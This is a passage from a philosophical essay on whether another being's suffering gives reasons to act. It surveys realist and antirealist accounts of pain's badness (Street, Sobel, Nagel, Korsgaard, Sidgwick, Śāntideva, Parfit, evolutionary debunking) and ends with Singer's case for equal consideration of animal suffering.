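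Non-naturalists hold that badness is something beyond the facts that describe the world. Carlsmith counts facts about experience among the descriptive facts, even if experience turns out not to be physical. So someone acquainted with a pain learns one more descriptive fact, namely what the pain is like. Carlsmith asks what would happen if the extra property of goodness belonged to eating bricks instead of pleasure. Our experience would be the same, and we would still believe that pleasure was good.

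A non-naturalist might reply that someone acquainted with a pain is acquainted with all its properties, including its badness. But a man with a pain in his side is not acquainted with the fact that his appendix is causing it. Perhaps he is acquainted with every way it feels, but non-naturalists do not think badness is a way of feeling. They could suppose instead that people have a special faculty for detecting value, but then other people could claim to have used it too. Carlsmith imagines a physicist, Phoebe, whose neighbour drugs her and shuts her in a machine that gives her a more pleasant life of illusion, though she had refused this in writing. A witness could claim to have detected that the neighbour wronged her, and that claim would not be about pleasure or pain.

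Naturalists hold that badness is a natural property, such as unpleasantness. If it is unpleasantness, people who have been in pain are acquainted with badness. But naturalists still have to show that "bad" refers to unpleasantness and not to something else. To do that, they have to analyze the concept of badness and perhaps study how people use the word, and being in pain helps with neither. Carlsmith thinks that everything important in Hewitt's theory depends on her definition, and nobody is directly acquainted with the truth of a definition.

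Hewitt's best reply is that "bad" may get its meaning the way "yellow" does. Nobody is acquainted with a definition of "yellow" either, but people who have seen lemons and canaries have the concept, and they need no further argument that yellow is how lemons look. If so, asking whether the awfulness of pain is bad is like asking whether the look of a lemon is yellow. But the witness calls what happened to Phoebe bad without meaning that anyone was in pain. Hewitt has to say that he is applying a word for a feeling to something that is not a feeling, which would be a strange mistake for so many people to make.

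Some antirealists also question how much "pain is bad" is supposed to mean. Nearly everyone accepts it in a loose sense, since people generally object to pain that brings no benefit. In a more demanding sense, it means that everyone should always prefer less pain to more, however mild the pain, and should make a proportionate effort to reduce it. No one could learn that just by noticing how pain feels, because it is a claim about how to behave towards pain in every part of life. The same goes for pleasure. Someone might prefer a short, easy life to a long struggle followed by millions of happy years, even if pleasure feels the same to them as to someone who would choose the struggle.

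This is a strong objection to deriving a complete theory of value from introspection. It barely weakens step 1, which requires only that suffering gives the sufferer some reason to end it. Carlsmith's argument is also compatible with step 1. He concludes that hedonists are "in the same meta-ethical boat as the rest of us", which is a problem for people who think that pleasure and pain are the only values we can know about. But the claim that suffering is bad for the sufferer does not require a special kind of knowledge. If we are justified in any of our convictions about value, we are presumably justified in this one.

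### Street's Pain Dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) approaches pain through evolution. She defines realism as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, which include considered judgements, desires, and the unreflective experience of something as calling for a response. Natural selection has heavily shaped these attitudes. Creatures inclined to attack their own offspring, for example, left few descendants.

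Street thinks that realists cannot explain how attitudes with this history could match truths that do not depend on them. If selection had nothing to do with those truths, our values could be largely correct only by extraordinary luck. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides set the course. If realists say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value, Street answers that a better explanation is that parents who value their children tend to keep them alive, whether or not children are valuable.

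Pain seems to offer the realist a reply to Street's evolutionary challenge. We evolved to feel pain when something damages our bodies, so if pain is bad by its nature, it is easy to explain how we came to know of something bad. Street responds with her Pain Dilemma, which depends on whether aversion is part of what makes a sensation a pain. She considers only the badness of pain for the person who has it, because she thinks this is the hardest case for an antirealist.

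If aversion is not part of pain, then pain is a sensation that someone could, in principle, enjoy. Street imagines a patient who stops minding the sensation thanks to medication, and who comes to like it after taking a miracle drug. If the cause is a broken leg, he should still let the leg heal, because he needs to walk. But a realist who thinks the sensation itself is bad must also say that he has a reason to get rid of it even apart from the injury. Street finds it more plausible that losing the sensation would be a small drawback of recovery.

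A realist might still insist that the patient is mistaken to like the sensation. In that case, Street says, the evolutionary problem returns. A creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have few descendants. This explains why nearly everyone thinks such sensations are bad, and the explanation doesn't assume that they are.

Suppose instead that aversion is part of pain, as Street thinks plausible. On this definition, a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it unreflectively takes it to count in favour of whatever would stop it. This does not require language, and Street thinks many or most animals are capable of it. Patients who say they feel the same sensation as before but that it no longer bothers them are then no longer in pain. But the badness of pain now depends on an evaluative attitude, which the realist denied.

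A realist about suffering can ignore half of the dilemma. Suffering feels bad by definition, so the patient who enjoys the sensation in his leg is not suffering, and the realist doesn't have to say that his state is bad for him. *The badness of pain* (Bradford 2020) presents enjoyed pain and pain that does not hurt as puzzles for the view that pain is bad because of how it feels, but these are puzzles about pain rather than suffering.

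Bartle (2022), in *Defending Normative Realism Against Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives a more ordinary example, the burning in his thighs when he cycles. He rather enjoys it on flat ground, finds it a nuisance as the hill gets steeper, and eventually finds it excruciating, although the sensation seems to change only in strength. Bartle is a realist, but he takes this to show that the sensation itself is not what is bad.

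Can a realist accept that the badness of suffering depends on the sufferer's aversion? Hewitt agrees with Street that the sensation is not bad without the reaction to it, but thinks Street has overlooked the possibility that the reaction is itself something felt, and is bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Derek Parfit similarly held that the bad thing is the conscious state of having a sensation that one dislikes. Bartle explains that Parfit meant an immediate dislike, like that felt in the first moments after stepping on a mousetrap, and not the further wish to be out of that state.

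One of Street's own examples helps the realist. She says Hitler's moral depravity depended on his attitudes, because he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. Realists can agree. They are realists because they think that, given his attitudes, he was depraved whatever stance anyone took on the matter. In the same way, they can say that being in a state one cannot bear is bad whatever stance anyone takes on that, even though not being able to bear it is an attitude. Street could reply that the sufferer's aversion, unlike Hitler's attitudes, is directed at the very sensation we are calling bad. That is true, but this realist now says that being in the unbearable state is bad, rather than the sensation itself.

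### If pain is usually bad

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune defends realists against Street without assuming that pain is bad. He considers what follows if pain is usually bad and pleasure usually good for the person who feels them, and what follows if that is false.

Skarsaune suggests that evolution got us to avoid harmful things largely by making them hurt. Our ancestors came to dislike burns, hunger and the loss of their friends because these were painful, and eventually came to believe that such things were bad. If pain is usually bad, those beliefs are mostly true. For them to be true, selection did not have to favour anyone for grasping truths about value, because it produced the painful experiences and our dislike of them together.

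If pain is usually not bad, we are wrong to think that aspirin is worth taking for a headache, or that patients are better off if the dentist numbs a tooth before drilling into it. Realists would then have to admit that many or most of our beliefs about value are false. Skarsaune argues that this is no objection to realism, because if pain is usually not bad, those beliefs are false.

Selection may also have misled us in ways unrelated to pain, for example by disposing us to favour our own group. Skarsaune thinks these influences are weaker, because people manage to reject them. Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, and most people he knows reject the idea that outsiders count for less. This is the least secure part of his argument, as he partly concedes, since it depends on how strong the various influences have been. His central point does not depend on their strength. Street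 holds that realists can link selection to truths about value only by claiming that our ancestors were selected for grasping those truths, and Skarsaune has described another link. He has not shown that pain is bad, and does not claim to.

Skarsaune also objects to Street's definition of realism. He thinks she shifts between talking about four different states: disliking a sensation, feeling pushed to stop it, taking it to be a reason to act, and taking it to be bad. If the last two are beliefs or something close to beliefs, they cannot be necessary for pain, because animals without concepts can feel pain. Disliking may well be necessary, but realists never said that the badness of pain was independent of the sufferer's dislikes. Among leading realists, Parfit mentions dislike in his account of pain, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel mentions involuntary aversion. Skarsaune would define realism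 as the view that truths about value do not depend on our beliefs or judgements.

Street did say that she was defining realism as she would understand it, so the dispute is partly, but not entirely, about a word. Suppose an ascetic with a severe toothache hates how it feels, yet sincerely judges that it gives him no reason at all to end it. He does not think that toothache is good for his soul, and no amount of reflection on his other values would change his mind. Skarsaune would say that he is mistaken. On one antirealist view that Street describes, people's reasons depend on what they would judge after full reflection on their values, so the ascetic is right. Most people would side with Skarsaune, which is some evidence for realism, although Street could offer an evolutionary explanation of why they do.

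### Wanting it to stop

Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, thinks that suffering is bad because we want it to stop. He begins with matters of taste. If one diner has more reason to order chocolate ice cream and another has more reason to order strawberry, the obvious explanation is that they prefer different flavours. Parfit and the philosopher Thomas Scanlon denied that desires provide reasons in this way, and tried to explain such cases by pleasure and pain instead.

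Sobel asks what philosophers mean by pleasure when they say its value does not depend on desire. If they mean an experience that a person wants for its own sake while having it, their explanation relies on desire after all. If they mean a distinctive sensation, like pins and needles, then someone could fail to like it, and Sobel cannot see what mistake that person would be making. Most of us would not seriously claim that everyone has more reason to eat chocolate than strawberry, whichever they like. The same choice arises for pain, which could be defined as a sensation that people want to be rid of or as a particular sensation that almost everyone happens to dislike.

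Scanlon replied that desire does help make an experience pleasant, but by changing what the experience is like. In his view, we have reason to bring about the whole experience, which includes the desire. He pointed out that wanting something in advance does not make it pleasant, since a person can look forward to a dish and then hate it.

Sobel's response can be put in terms of pain. Suppose a woman's dislike of a throbbing sensation gives it an extra, nasty quality. If this quality gives her a reason to end the experience only when she dislikes the quality, then two people could have an experience that feels the same to both, but only the one who dislikes the quality would have a reason to end it. If the quality gives her a reason whether or not she dislikes it, then she could have a reason to end an experience that she doesn't mind at all.

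This is a problem for Hewitt too. Her best answer is that the nasty quality is what disliking feels like, so nobody could feel it without disliking something. That is plausible, but if the feeling and the dislike always occur together, it is hard to see what could show that the woman's reason comes from the feeling and not from the dislike.

Desire-based views have difficulty with future pain. A man who will have a tooth out next month may not care now how much it will hurt. If only his present desires count, he has no reason to ask for an anaesthetic, which is absurd. Scanlon noted that a defender of desire-based views can avoid this result by counting future desires as well, and Sobel sees no obstacle to doing so. Sobel adds that desires about an experience one is now having may carry special authority, because nobody is better placed to judge what it is like. On Sobel's amended view, as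 on Parfit's, the man should ask for the anaesthetic because he will hate the pain when it comes.

### What realists and antirealists agree on

Street says that pain may well be bad and disputes only the realist's account of why. Sobel does not deny that people with toothache have a reason to see a dentist. Realists such as Hewitt and Bartle accept that a sensation is not bad merely because it resembles sensations that usually hurt. Both sides can also accept that some pain is worth bearing for the sake of something else.

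The exception is the nihilist, who appears in a dialogue in Carlsmith's essay and thinks that nothing is good or bad. The nihilist would agree that the migraine feels bad to the woman and that she wants it to stop, but would deny that it gives her a reason to take the pill. The nihilist's view is hard to believe during a migraine, but that does not prove it false.

The agreement extends to animals. On Street's account, a sensation is a pain because the sufferer is averse to it, and many animals are capable of such aversion. An antirealist who follows her must therefore accept that if the calf's agony is bad for the calf, it is bad because of the calf's own aversion, whatever the walker thinks. It would have been just as bad if nobody had come along the path.

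## Does another's suffering give me a reason to act?

The walker can accept that the calf's agony is bad for the calf and still ask what that has to do with him. If his own leg were caught in the wire, his pain would give him a reason to cut himself free. Step 2 of the argument requires the calf's pain to give him a reason too, even if he feels no pity and has nothing to gain.

The best-known argument that another's suffering gives me a reason to act comes from *The Limits of Objectivity* (Nagel 1979), three lectures that Thomas Nagel gave at Oxford. Nagel distinguished two kinds of reason, using names he took from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it. If people have reason to do whatever is in their own interest, and some event would benefit Jones and harm Smith, then Jones has a reason to want it to happen and Smith has the same reason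 to want it not to. An agent-neutral reason contains no such reference. If everyone has a reason to want less wretchedness in the world, then Jones and Smith both have that reason, no matter who is wretched.

Nagel calls both kinds objective, because Jones can step back from his own position and recognise Smith's reason even if he doesn't share it. So an egoist need not be a sceptic. He can hold that there are true answers about what each person has reason to do, and that all of them refer to that person's own good.

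### Nagel's burn patients

Nagel asks what someone would say about pain if he set aside his own place in the world and considered what reasons people have. He compares three hypotheses:

- Pain has no value that anyone could recognise from outside.
- Pain has only agent-relative value. Each person has a reason to avoid his own pain, but not other people's, unless some other kind of reason comes in.
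- Pain has agent-neutral value as well. Anyone has a reason to want any pain to stop.

On the first hypothesis, an observer could not even say that a man has a reason to keep his hand off a hot stove. Nagel invites his audience to try withholding that judgement and doubts that they can, so the serious choice is between the other two hypotheses.

Nagel finds it very peculiar to hold that pain has only agent-relative value. On that view, a man with a headache must say that he has a reason to take an aspirin, but that there is no reason for him to have one, and he must say the same about everyone else. Looking at the world from outside, he will see people each pursuing something that matters only to themselves.

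A person can have a reason to pursue a goal without others having a reason to care whether he succeeds. Someone watching a chess match can think that each player has a reason to try to win without thinking that it matters who does. Nagel allows for such cases, and says that he finds the values of people who want to run twenty-six miles completely alien. But he thinks that pain is different from a project. Nobody decides to want his pain to stop. Anyone who has a burn wants this without training or persuasion, and Nagel says that the sufferer wants the pain to go away because it is bad. When one person's goal gives others no reason to act, we can usually explain this by saying that the goal expresses values they do not share, but we cannot explain the desire to be rid of a burn's pain that way.

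Nagel then imagines several people in hospital with severe burns after a fire. One of them understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But he cannot see why the neighbour's pain should give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller. Nagel calls this question crazy, because the answer is obvious: the neighbour's pain is just as awful as his own. Nagel would reject the answer that the patient will sleep better if the groaning stops, because it gets the patient's reason wrong.

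On this diagnosis, the patient misplaces the burden of proof by assuming that there are no agent-neutral reasons until somebody proves that there are. Nagel thinks that once we can conceive of such reasons, their existence is one of the hypotheses, and in the case of burns the most natural one. To defeat it, someone would need to show that pain plays a good or harmless part in some larger cosmic order, or that agent-neutral reasons are impossible. Nagel thinks nobody has done either.

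Nagel finds his conclusion self-evident, and admits that this is a handicap because he has nothing more certain to support it with. He says that denying it is unreasonable but not inconsistent. He compares the denial with Hume's example of a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger, and who neither contradicts himself nor expects anything false. Nagel therefore offers a bridge premise instead of trying to deduce an "ought" from an "is", and argues that it would be less reasonable to reject the premise than to accept it. For him, the impersonal badness of pain just is the fact that anyone who can view the world objectively has a reason to want it to stop.

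His conclusion is mainly about what people have reason to want. The walker might want the calf to be free and still do nothing. But if he has a reason to want its pain to stop, and could stop it with one cut, it is hard to see how he could have no reason to make the cut. This doesn't settle whether he must do so if it would ruin his coat.

### Why equal awfulness may not be enough

Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects to Nagel that even if any two people's burns are equally awful, it does not follow that either burn is bad from everyone's point of view. Nagel would need a reason to think that the awfulness is itself agent-neutral, and Carlson thinks Nagel gives none.

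Suppose two women are running for mayor, and losing would be exactly as bad for one as for the other. Neither infers from this that she has a reason to want her rival not to lose. In the same way, the burn patient can agree that his neighbour's pain is as awful for the neighbour as his own is for him, and still ask whether this gives him a reason to act.

Carlson is right about the logic, but Nagel had already conceded that the evidence does not entail that burns are impersonally bad. They disagree about whether evidence can support that claim without entailing it. Nagel's main evidence is most people's reaction to the patient's question. Perhaps they are reacting to something else, such as his coldness towards a man in the next bed who was burned in the same fire. We can test this by imagining the neighbour in a hospital on another continent, where nobody in the patient's ward will ever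 hear of him. Most people would care less, but few would say that it no longer mattered whether he got a painkiller. That result favours Nagel, though an egoist can still insist that most people are wrong.

### Reasons that people share

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993), thinks Nagel's choice of hypotheses leaves something out, because a reason can be a reason for everyone in two different ways. On the view she calls Objective Realism, value gives everyone reasons simply because it exists, as the sun gives light to everybody. On the view she prefers, Intersubjectivism, the neighbour's pain is bad for the neighbour first, and it gives other people reasons because of their relation to him. The pain is bad for everyone because it is bad for him, and it is not bad independently of being bad for someone.

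Korsgaard thinks that Nagel wavers between these views but leans towards realism, as when he writes in a later book that pain has, "so to speak, a life of its own". She finds material for the other view in his first book, *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where he imagines asking a man who is tormenting a stranger how he would like it if somebody did that to him. The man would resent it as well as dislike it, and to resent it is to think that the tormentor has a reason to stop, namely that his victim dislikes it. But to that tormentor, he would be just some person. He therefore already believes that one person's dislike of torment gives strangers a reason to stop, and he should admit that his own victim's dislike gives him one.

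An egoist could escape the argument by resenting nobody. He would have to regard his tormentor as he regards a falling rock, as something to get away from but not to blame. That attitude is consistent, but few people could keep it up while someone was hurting them. The argument also applies to failing to help, since most people caught in barbed wire would resent a man who looked at them and walked on.

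Korsgaard's view has a consequence for aggregation, which means adding different individuals' suffering into one total. If everything good or bad is good or bad for someone, then each person's happiness is good for that person, but the total is good for nobody. She concludes that it is natural for people who hold her view to deny that the total is a value at all. An Objective Realist, by contrast, may say that two people's happiness is better than one person's. So two people could agree that a stranger's toothache gives them a reason to help, but disagree about whether ten toothaches are worse than one.

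The view has more difficulty with the calf. If reasons come from relations between people, it is not obvious that everyone must share them. Korsgaard raises this problem herself, and suggests that common humanity is one source of value and that friendships, marriages and local communities may be others. None of these connects the walker to a calf, which cannot resent him or ask how he would like it. An Intersubjectivist therefore needs a further argument to include animals. Realists don't, because, as Korsgaard observes, they would have to count an animal's pain as bad in the same way whether or not the animal can reflect on its reasons. The suffering principle covers every being that can suffer, so it fits more easily with Nagel's view than with hers.

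### Sidgwick and the egoist

A century before Nagel, the English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick tried to find moral principles as evident as the axioms of mathematics. One of them, the principle of universal benevolence in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), requires each person to give anyone else's good the same weight as his own, unless he judges impartially that the other person's good is smaller, or is less sure that he can recognise it or bring it about. A man may therefore spend more time on his own toothache than on a stranger's because he knows more about it and can do more to relieve it, but not just because it is his.

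Sidgwick found it just as reasonable for a person to aim at his own greatest good as at the good of everyone. The two aims often coincide, because being kind to others tends to benefit oneself, but when they conflict, as Hauskeller (2015) explains, we cannot use reason to determine what we ought to do. Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason and never resolved it.

Sidgwick could see how to answer one kind of egoist. A man who says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, and not just good for him, has no reason to leave out other people's happiness, which is good in the same way. This argument fails against a more careful egoist, who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness and makes no claim about what is good from the point of view of the universe. He can add that the difference between one person and another is real and fundamental, and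 that he is concerned with his own life in a way he is not concerned with anyone else's.

Sidgwick noticed that this last claim can be challenged. An egoist gives up present pleasures for the sake of his own future. But Hume had suggested that the self is only a series of experiences. Sidgwick asked why, if that is so, one part of the series should care more about a later part than about some other series. A Buddhist monk had asked almost the same question about eleven hundred years earlier.

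### Suffering without an owner

Śāntideva, whom tradition places at the Indian monastic university of Nālandā in the eighth century, is the reputed author of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*. It is a guide for bodhisattvas, people who commit themselves to freeing all beings from suffering. Verses 90 to 103 of its eighth chapter urge the reader to protect others as he protects himself. Priest, Garfield and Jenkins, in *The Śāntideva Passage*, translate the verses and discuss how to read them. The main moves are these:

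- Others dislike fear and suffering just as I do, so what is so special about me that I defend only myself? (94–96)
- If I ignore their suffering because it does not hurt me, why do I guard against my future suffering, which does not hurt me now? (97–98)
- A person is a series and a collection, like an army, and such things are unreal. So there is nobody to whom suffering belongs. (101)
- Since no suffering has an owner, people should relieve it simply because it is suffering. (102)
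- Nobody disputes that suffering is to be relieved, and if any of it is, all of it is. (103)

The Indian commentator Prajñākaramati explains the comparison. A line of ants is nothing apart from ants arranged one behind another, and an army is nothing apart from its elephants, horses and foot-soldiers. Buddhists accept that people exist in the everyday sense, but deny that a person is anything more than a stream of physical and mental events.

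Priest and colleagues report that the verses on ownerless suffering seem to be the work of a later editor. The older version of the passage compared living beings to the parts of one body, where the hand protects the foot. The two ideas are in tension, since the body comparison expands the self and the idea of ownerless suffering does away with it.

In *Madhyamaka Ethics*, Finnigan (2018) sets out an argument, based on the earlier verses, that does not assume that suffering is ownerless. It has the same structure as an argument against discrimination: pain is bad and should be prevented, nothing relevant distinguishes me from other people, and so I have no good reason to prevent my own pain before theirs. The egoist will answer that my pain being mine is a relevant difference.

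Verse 97 is a good reply to the egoist. Priest and colleagues note that nobody can prevent pain he is already feeling, so prudence can only be about future pain. If the egoist's only reason for ignoring a stranger's pain is that it does not hurt him now, he should also ignore the pain he will feel at the dentist next week. But he can answer that he is connected to his future self in ways he is not connected to a stranger. If he drinks too much tonight, he will cause tomorrow's hangover, and the person who has it will have his memories and plans.

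### Williams, Siderits and the case for ownerless pain

The verses about ownerless suffering seem designed to remove this last difference. Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, argued in 1998 that they fail. A man can put himself first as long as he can tell himself apart from other people, and everyday distinctions between people are enough for that. So the argument would work only if Śāntideva denied that people exist even in the everyday sense, which would leave neither bodhisattvas nor anyone for them to help. Williams also thought that pain that nobody feels makes no sense, and that Śāntideva was deriving an "ought" from an "is".

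The last charge is the easiest to answer. Finnigan observes that one premise is already that pain is bad and should be prevented, so the conclusion does not come from the facts about persons alone. Those facts may remove an excuse for ignoring other people's pain, but the reason to relieve it has to come from the premise about pain.

Williams's point about Archibald is less decisive than it looks. In *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, Stephen Harris (2011) replies that Śāntideva need not deny that we can tell people apart. He can say that the difference is only a convention and so does not justify favouring oneself. Similarly, an employer's ability to tell men from women does not justify paying them differently.

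Mark Siderits, a philosopher who has defended Śāntideva against Williams, offers a stronger version. He argues that persons are not ultimately real, so if pain is real, it must be impersonal. Either this impersonal pain is bad or no pain is, including what we call our own. Siderits finds the second option absurd, so he concludes that pain is impersonally bad. He thinks we treat a stream of events as one person because doing so is useful. For example, whoever flosses tonight is well placed to prevent gum disease in a particular mouth next year, and thinking "that will be me" motivates them to do it. But on his view, the real reason to floss is that gum disease hurts. When favouring one's own future would leave more pain overall, the habit no longer serves its purpose, and one should help others instead.

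Harris rejects this too. Most people believe that suffering should be relieved and that it is all right to give one's own welfare some priority. Śāntideva uses the doctrine that there is no self to discredit the second belief, then appeals to common agreement to support the first. But perhaps people hold the first belief only because they think of suffering as belonging to someone who endures. To test this, Harris imagines a world containing only isolated flashes of suffering, unconnected with any other mental events. He finds that he has no intuitions about whether anyone ought to remove them.

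Harris thinks Śāntideva faces a dilemma. If the connections between earlier and later stages of a life matter, then I have a reason to put my own future first. If they do not matter, I am free to care about nobody's future, including my own. In verse 103, Śāntideva says that we should relieve either all suffering or none, and Harris asks what stops us from choosing none. He concludes that no reconstruction of the argument succeeds, and suggests that the verses may be meditation exercises for reducing selfishness.

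The option of choosing none is weaker than Harris suggests, at least as a worry about suffering. Suppose a woman is dying in agony and has a minute to live. She has almost no future and may be too confused to know who she is, but a nurse with morphine would not think relief pointless. So our concern does not depend much on how long the sufferer will last. It may well depend on someone feeling the pain, if only for that minute. Harris's flashes are hard to judge because it is unclear whether anyone feels them. A follower of Śāntideva can give up the claim that pain has no subject and still hold that no subject endures.

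That makes the nihilist's choice unattractive but not contradictory. It also does not establish a reason to help strangers, because an egoist may say that the dying woman's pain is bad only for her.

### Parfit's moderate claim and Wolf's objection

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) describes a middle position between caring about everyone's suffering and caring about nobody's. *Altruism in the charnel ground* (Harris 2018) compares Parfit with Śāntideva. Parfit held that a person's identity over time consists in more particular facts, chiefly psychological connections such as memories, beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact, such as a soul. In his best-known example, a machine scans a man's body, destroys it and builds a perfect copy on Mars. One day it fails to destroy the original, leaving two of him. Parfit thought there was no definite answer to which one is really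 the same man, even for somebody who knows everything that happened.

What follows for self-interest? Parfit thought that two answers were defensible:

- On the extreme claim, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures.
- On the moderate claim, psychological connection and continuity give us a reason for special concern, and nothing else does.

These connections come in degrees. A woman of thirty will be closely connected to herself at thirty-one and far less so to herself at seventy. On the moderate claim, she therefore has less reason for special concern about her old age, and her attitude to the old woman becomes more like her attitude to another person. Parfit found this consoling, and wrote that the difference between his life and other people's remained but was smaller. Someone who accepts the moderate claim need not choose between relieving all suffering and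 relieving none. She can give priority to those closest to her present self without believing in a soul.

Susan Wolf, replying to Parfit in 1986, was willing to accept his account of what persons are but denied that it determines what we should care about. Whole human lives matter to us because they can contain things that short stretches cannot, such as lasting friendships, artistic achievements and moral commitments. If parents cared only about people who were strongly psychologically connected to their small child, they would have no great concern for the adult that the child will become. Harris illustrates the point with the Buddhist example of a chariot. "Chariot" is only a name for an arrangement of parts, but we have good reasons to group the parts that way, because the arrangement goes fast.

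Parfit answered that there are practical reasons to care about persons, but that this concern is still irrational because it comes from a mistaken belief in a further fact. Harris thinks this misses Wolf's point, since a woman can care about her whole life for practical reasons while knowing exactly what it consists of. He also sees a problem for Siderits, because thinking of oneself as lasting for decades helps with learning the violin and staying married as well as with flossing, so reducing pain is not the habit's only purpose.

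Harris adds what seems the most damaging point. Śāntideva asks what is so special about me, given that everyone dislikes suffering equally. If that question is hard to answer for someone who is only a stream of connected events, it should also be hard for someone with an immortal soul, because a soul would not make his toothache any worse than a stranger's. So whether persons have souls does little to settle whether we should be impartial. The argument rests on the verses that ask that question, and they give readers who reject Buddhist metaphysics as much reason to be impartial as they give readers who accept it.

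In the same paper, Harris withdraws part of his earlier view and accepts that the passage is also meant to convince. He finds a reply to Wolf earlier in the chapter, where Śāntideva contemplates rotting corpses in a charnel ground and the unreliability of wealth, fame and love. If ordinary lives cannot give lasting satisfaction, they lack the richness that Wolf thinks justifies our concern for them. This reply is only as strong as its bleak view of life, which a contented gardener with old friends has little reason to accept.

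### Can evolution settle the matter?

If neither logic nor metaphysics refutes the egoist, perhaps we can explain away his conviction. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that explaining it away resolves Sidgwick's dualism in favour of impartiality. They are responding to Street's evolutionary challenge, which they think casts much more doubt on some beliefs than on others.

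De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that selection cannot be the direct cause of anyone's belief in universal benevolence, because a creature that cared as much about strangers as about itself and its young would probably have left fewer descendants. They explain the belief as a by-product of reason, which helped our ancestors solve practical problems and then led them to some truths that did not help them survive. Selection would, however, have led people to think their own interests special whether or not they are. If that is why the egoist thinks his interests are special, his conviction is not evidence that they are.

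Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, replies that the same reasoning threatens the belief that suffering is bad. Evolution explains that belief more easily than almost any other belief about value, for the reason Street gave about broken bones. Universal benevolence requires us to count everybody's good equally but does not specify what that good is. If we have no grounds for thinking that pain is bad for anyone, we have nothing to be impartial about. Kahane gives the example of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great and then discover that they have all been brainwashed. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great at all, rather than resume their disagreement.

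De Lazari-Radek and Singer might say that the belief about pain survives because careful reflection confirms it, but Kahane points out that many people say the same about favouring their own children. De Lazari-Radek and Singer might instead follow Skarsaune, who showed how natural selection could have led us to true beliefs about pain if pain is bad. A defender of partiality can likewise start by assuming that partiality is justified. Or they might give up moral realism, which would protect both beliefs from Street's challenge. But antirealists like Street hold that people's actual attitudes determine what is morally true, and most people's attitudes are not impartial.

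In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, Bramble (2017) defends de Lazari-Radek and Singer by challenging the claim that evolution easily explains our belief that pain is bad. An animal that already hates pain gains little from also believing that pain is bad, so we need to explain the hatred. The usual explanation is that hating pain led animals to avoid injury. Bramble suggests instead that even simple creatures may have hated pain from the start because it is bad, and that selection then favoured those whose injuries happened to hurt.

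This is possible, but Bramble offers little evidence for it. He admits that the hatred of pain and its link with injury may have evolved together, and that this would undermine the belief. He rejects that explanation because any feeling could then have played pain's role, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. But if selection had made us hate another feeling as fiercely, that feeling would presumably seem to deserve it too.

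Kahane's argument gives the egoist little support. The egoist also believes that his own pain is bad, and he needs some way to protect that belief from debunking. Once he has one, he and Nagel return to the dispute Sidgwick left unresolved, each relying on what seems evident to him on reflection.

There are also doubts about whether evolution favours egoism. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (named after the paper it discusses), argues that selection would produce people with some bias towards themselves and some concern for their relatives. Neither pure egoism nor pure impartiality fits that description, so egoism is at least as safe from debunking as benevolence. A belief's usefulness doesn't count against it either, since arithmetic is both useful and true. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and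 Moral Psychology*, argues that rational benevolence is open to debunking too.

Crisp once defended something like Sidgwick's dualism but now doubts egoism, partly because it depends on a common-sense view of personal identity that he finds insecure. He imagines visiting two planets. On the first, the inhabitants will sacrifice value for no reason, choosing less happiness over more when nothing else is at stake. On the second, they are entirely unselfish, giving no weight to whether a benefit goes to themselves or someone else. Crisp finds the first group's rationality more open to doubt.

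The second planet is a problem for an egoist who thinks each person has reason to pursue only his own good, because he must say that its inhabitants constantly act without reason. The walker avoids this problem because he claims only that he may leave the calf where it is. To test his view, we need a third planet, where people know exactly what agony is like but see no reason to relieve anyone's except their own. One of them lies trapped under a tree, and the others step around him. They are not cruel, and if he asks why they don't stop, they truthfully answer that it doesn't hurt them. Anyone who thinks they are overlooking a reason agrees with Nagel, though nothing in this debate would force the inhabitants to admit it.

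## Does consistency require equal concern for everyone who can suffer?

Someone can agree with Nagel that a burn gives everybody a reason to help, and still think that a child's burn gives a far stronger reason than a calf's, even if the two burns hurt equally. That person accepts step 2 of the argument but rejects step 3, that the reason has the same strength whoever suffers. Peter Singer's case for step 3 starts from a belief most of his readers hold, that all human beings are equal. He argues that they cannot keep this belief and also discount the suffering of animals.

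Simplified a little, his reasoning in *Animal Liberation* (1975) runs:

1. The claim that all human beings are equal prescribes how to treat people. It does not describe them.
2. What it prescribes is equal consideration of interests, which means giving like interests the same weight whoever has them.
3. Any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and a being that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything has no interests at all.
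4. A being's species is as irrelevant to the weight of its interests as a person's race.
5. So equal suffering counts equally, whatever the species of the sufferer.

The argument starts from a moral belief, so it does not try to derive an "ought" from an "is". But it will not persuade a reader who thinks some people's pain matters less than other people's.

To support the opening premise, Singer, in the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011), imagines a society that ranks its members by intelligence tests. People who score above 125 may own slaves, those between 100 and 125 are free but may not own slaves, and those below 100 are the slaves of the top group. Hardly anyone would accept this society, even if the tests were perfectly accurate, so belief in human equality can't depend on equal ability. Singer finds the same thought in a letter by Thomas Jefferson, a slave owner who hoped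 to see his doubts about black people's intellect refuted, but wrote that whatever their talent, "it is no measure of their rights". In another chapter, "Equality for Animals?", Singer contends that a principle broad enough to cover all human beings, despite their differences, cannot be limited to humans.

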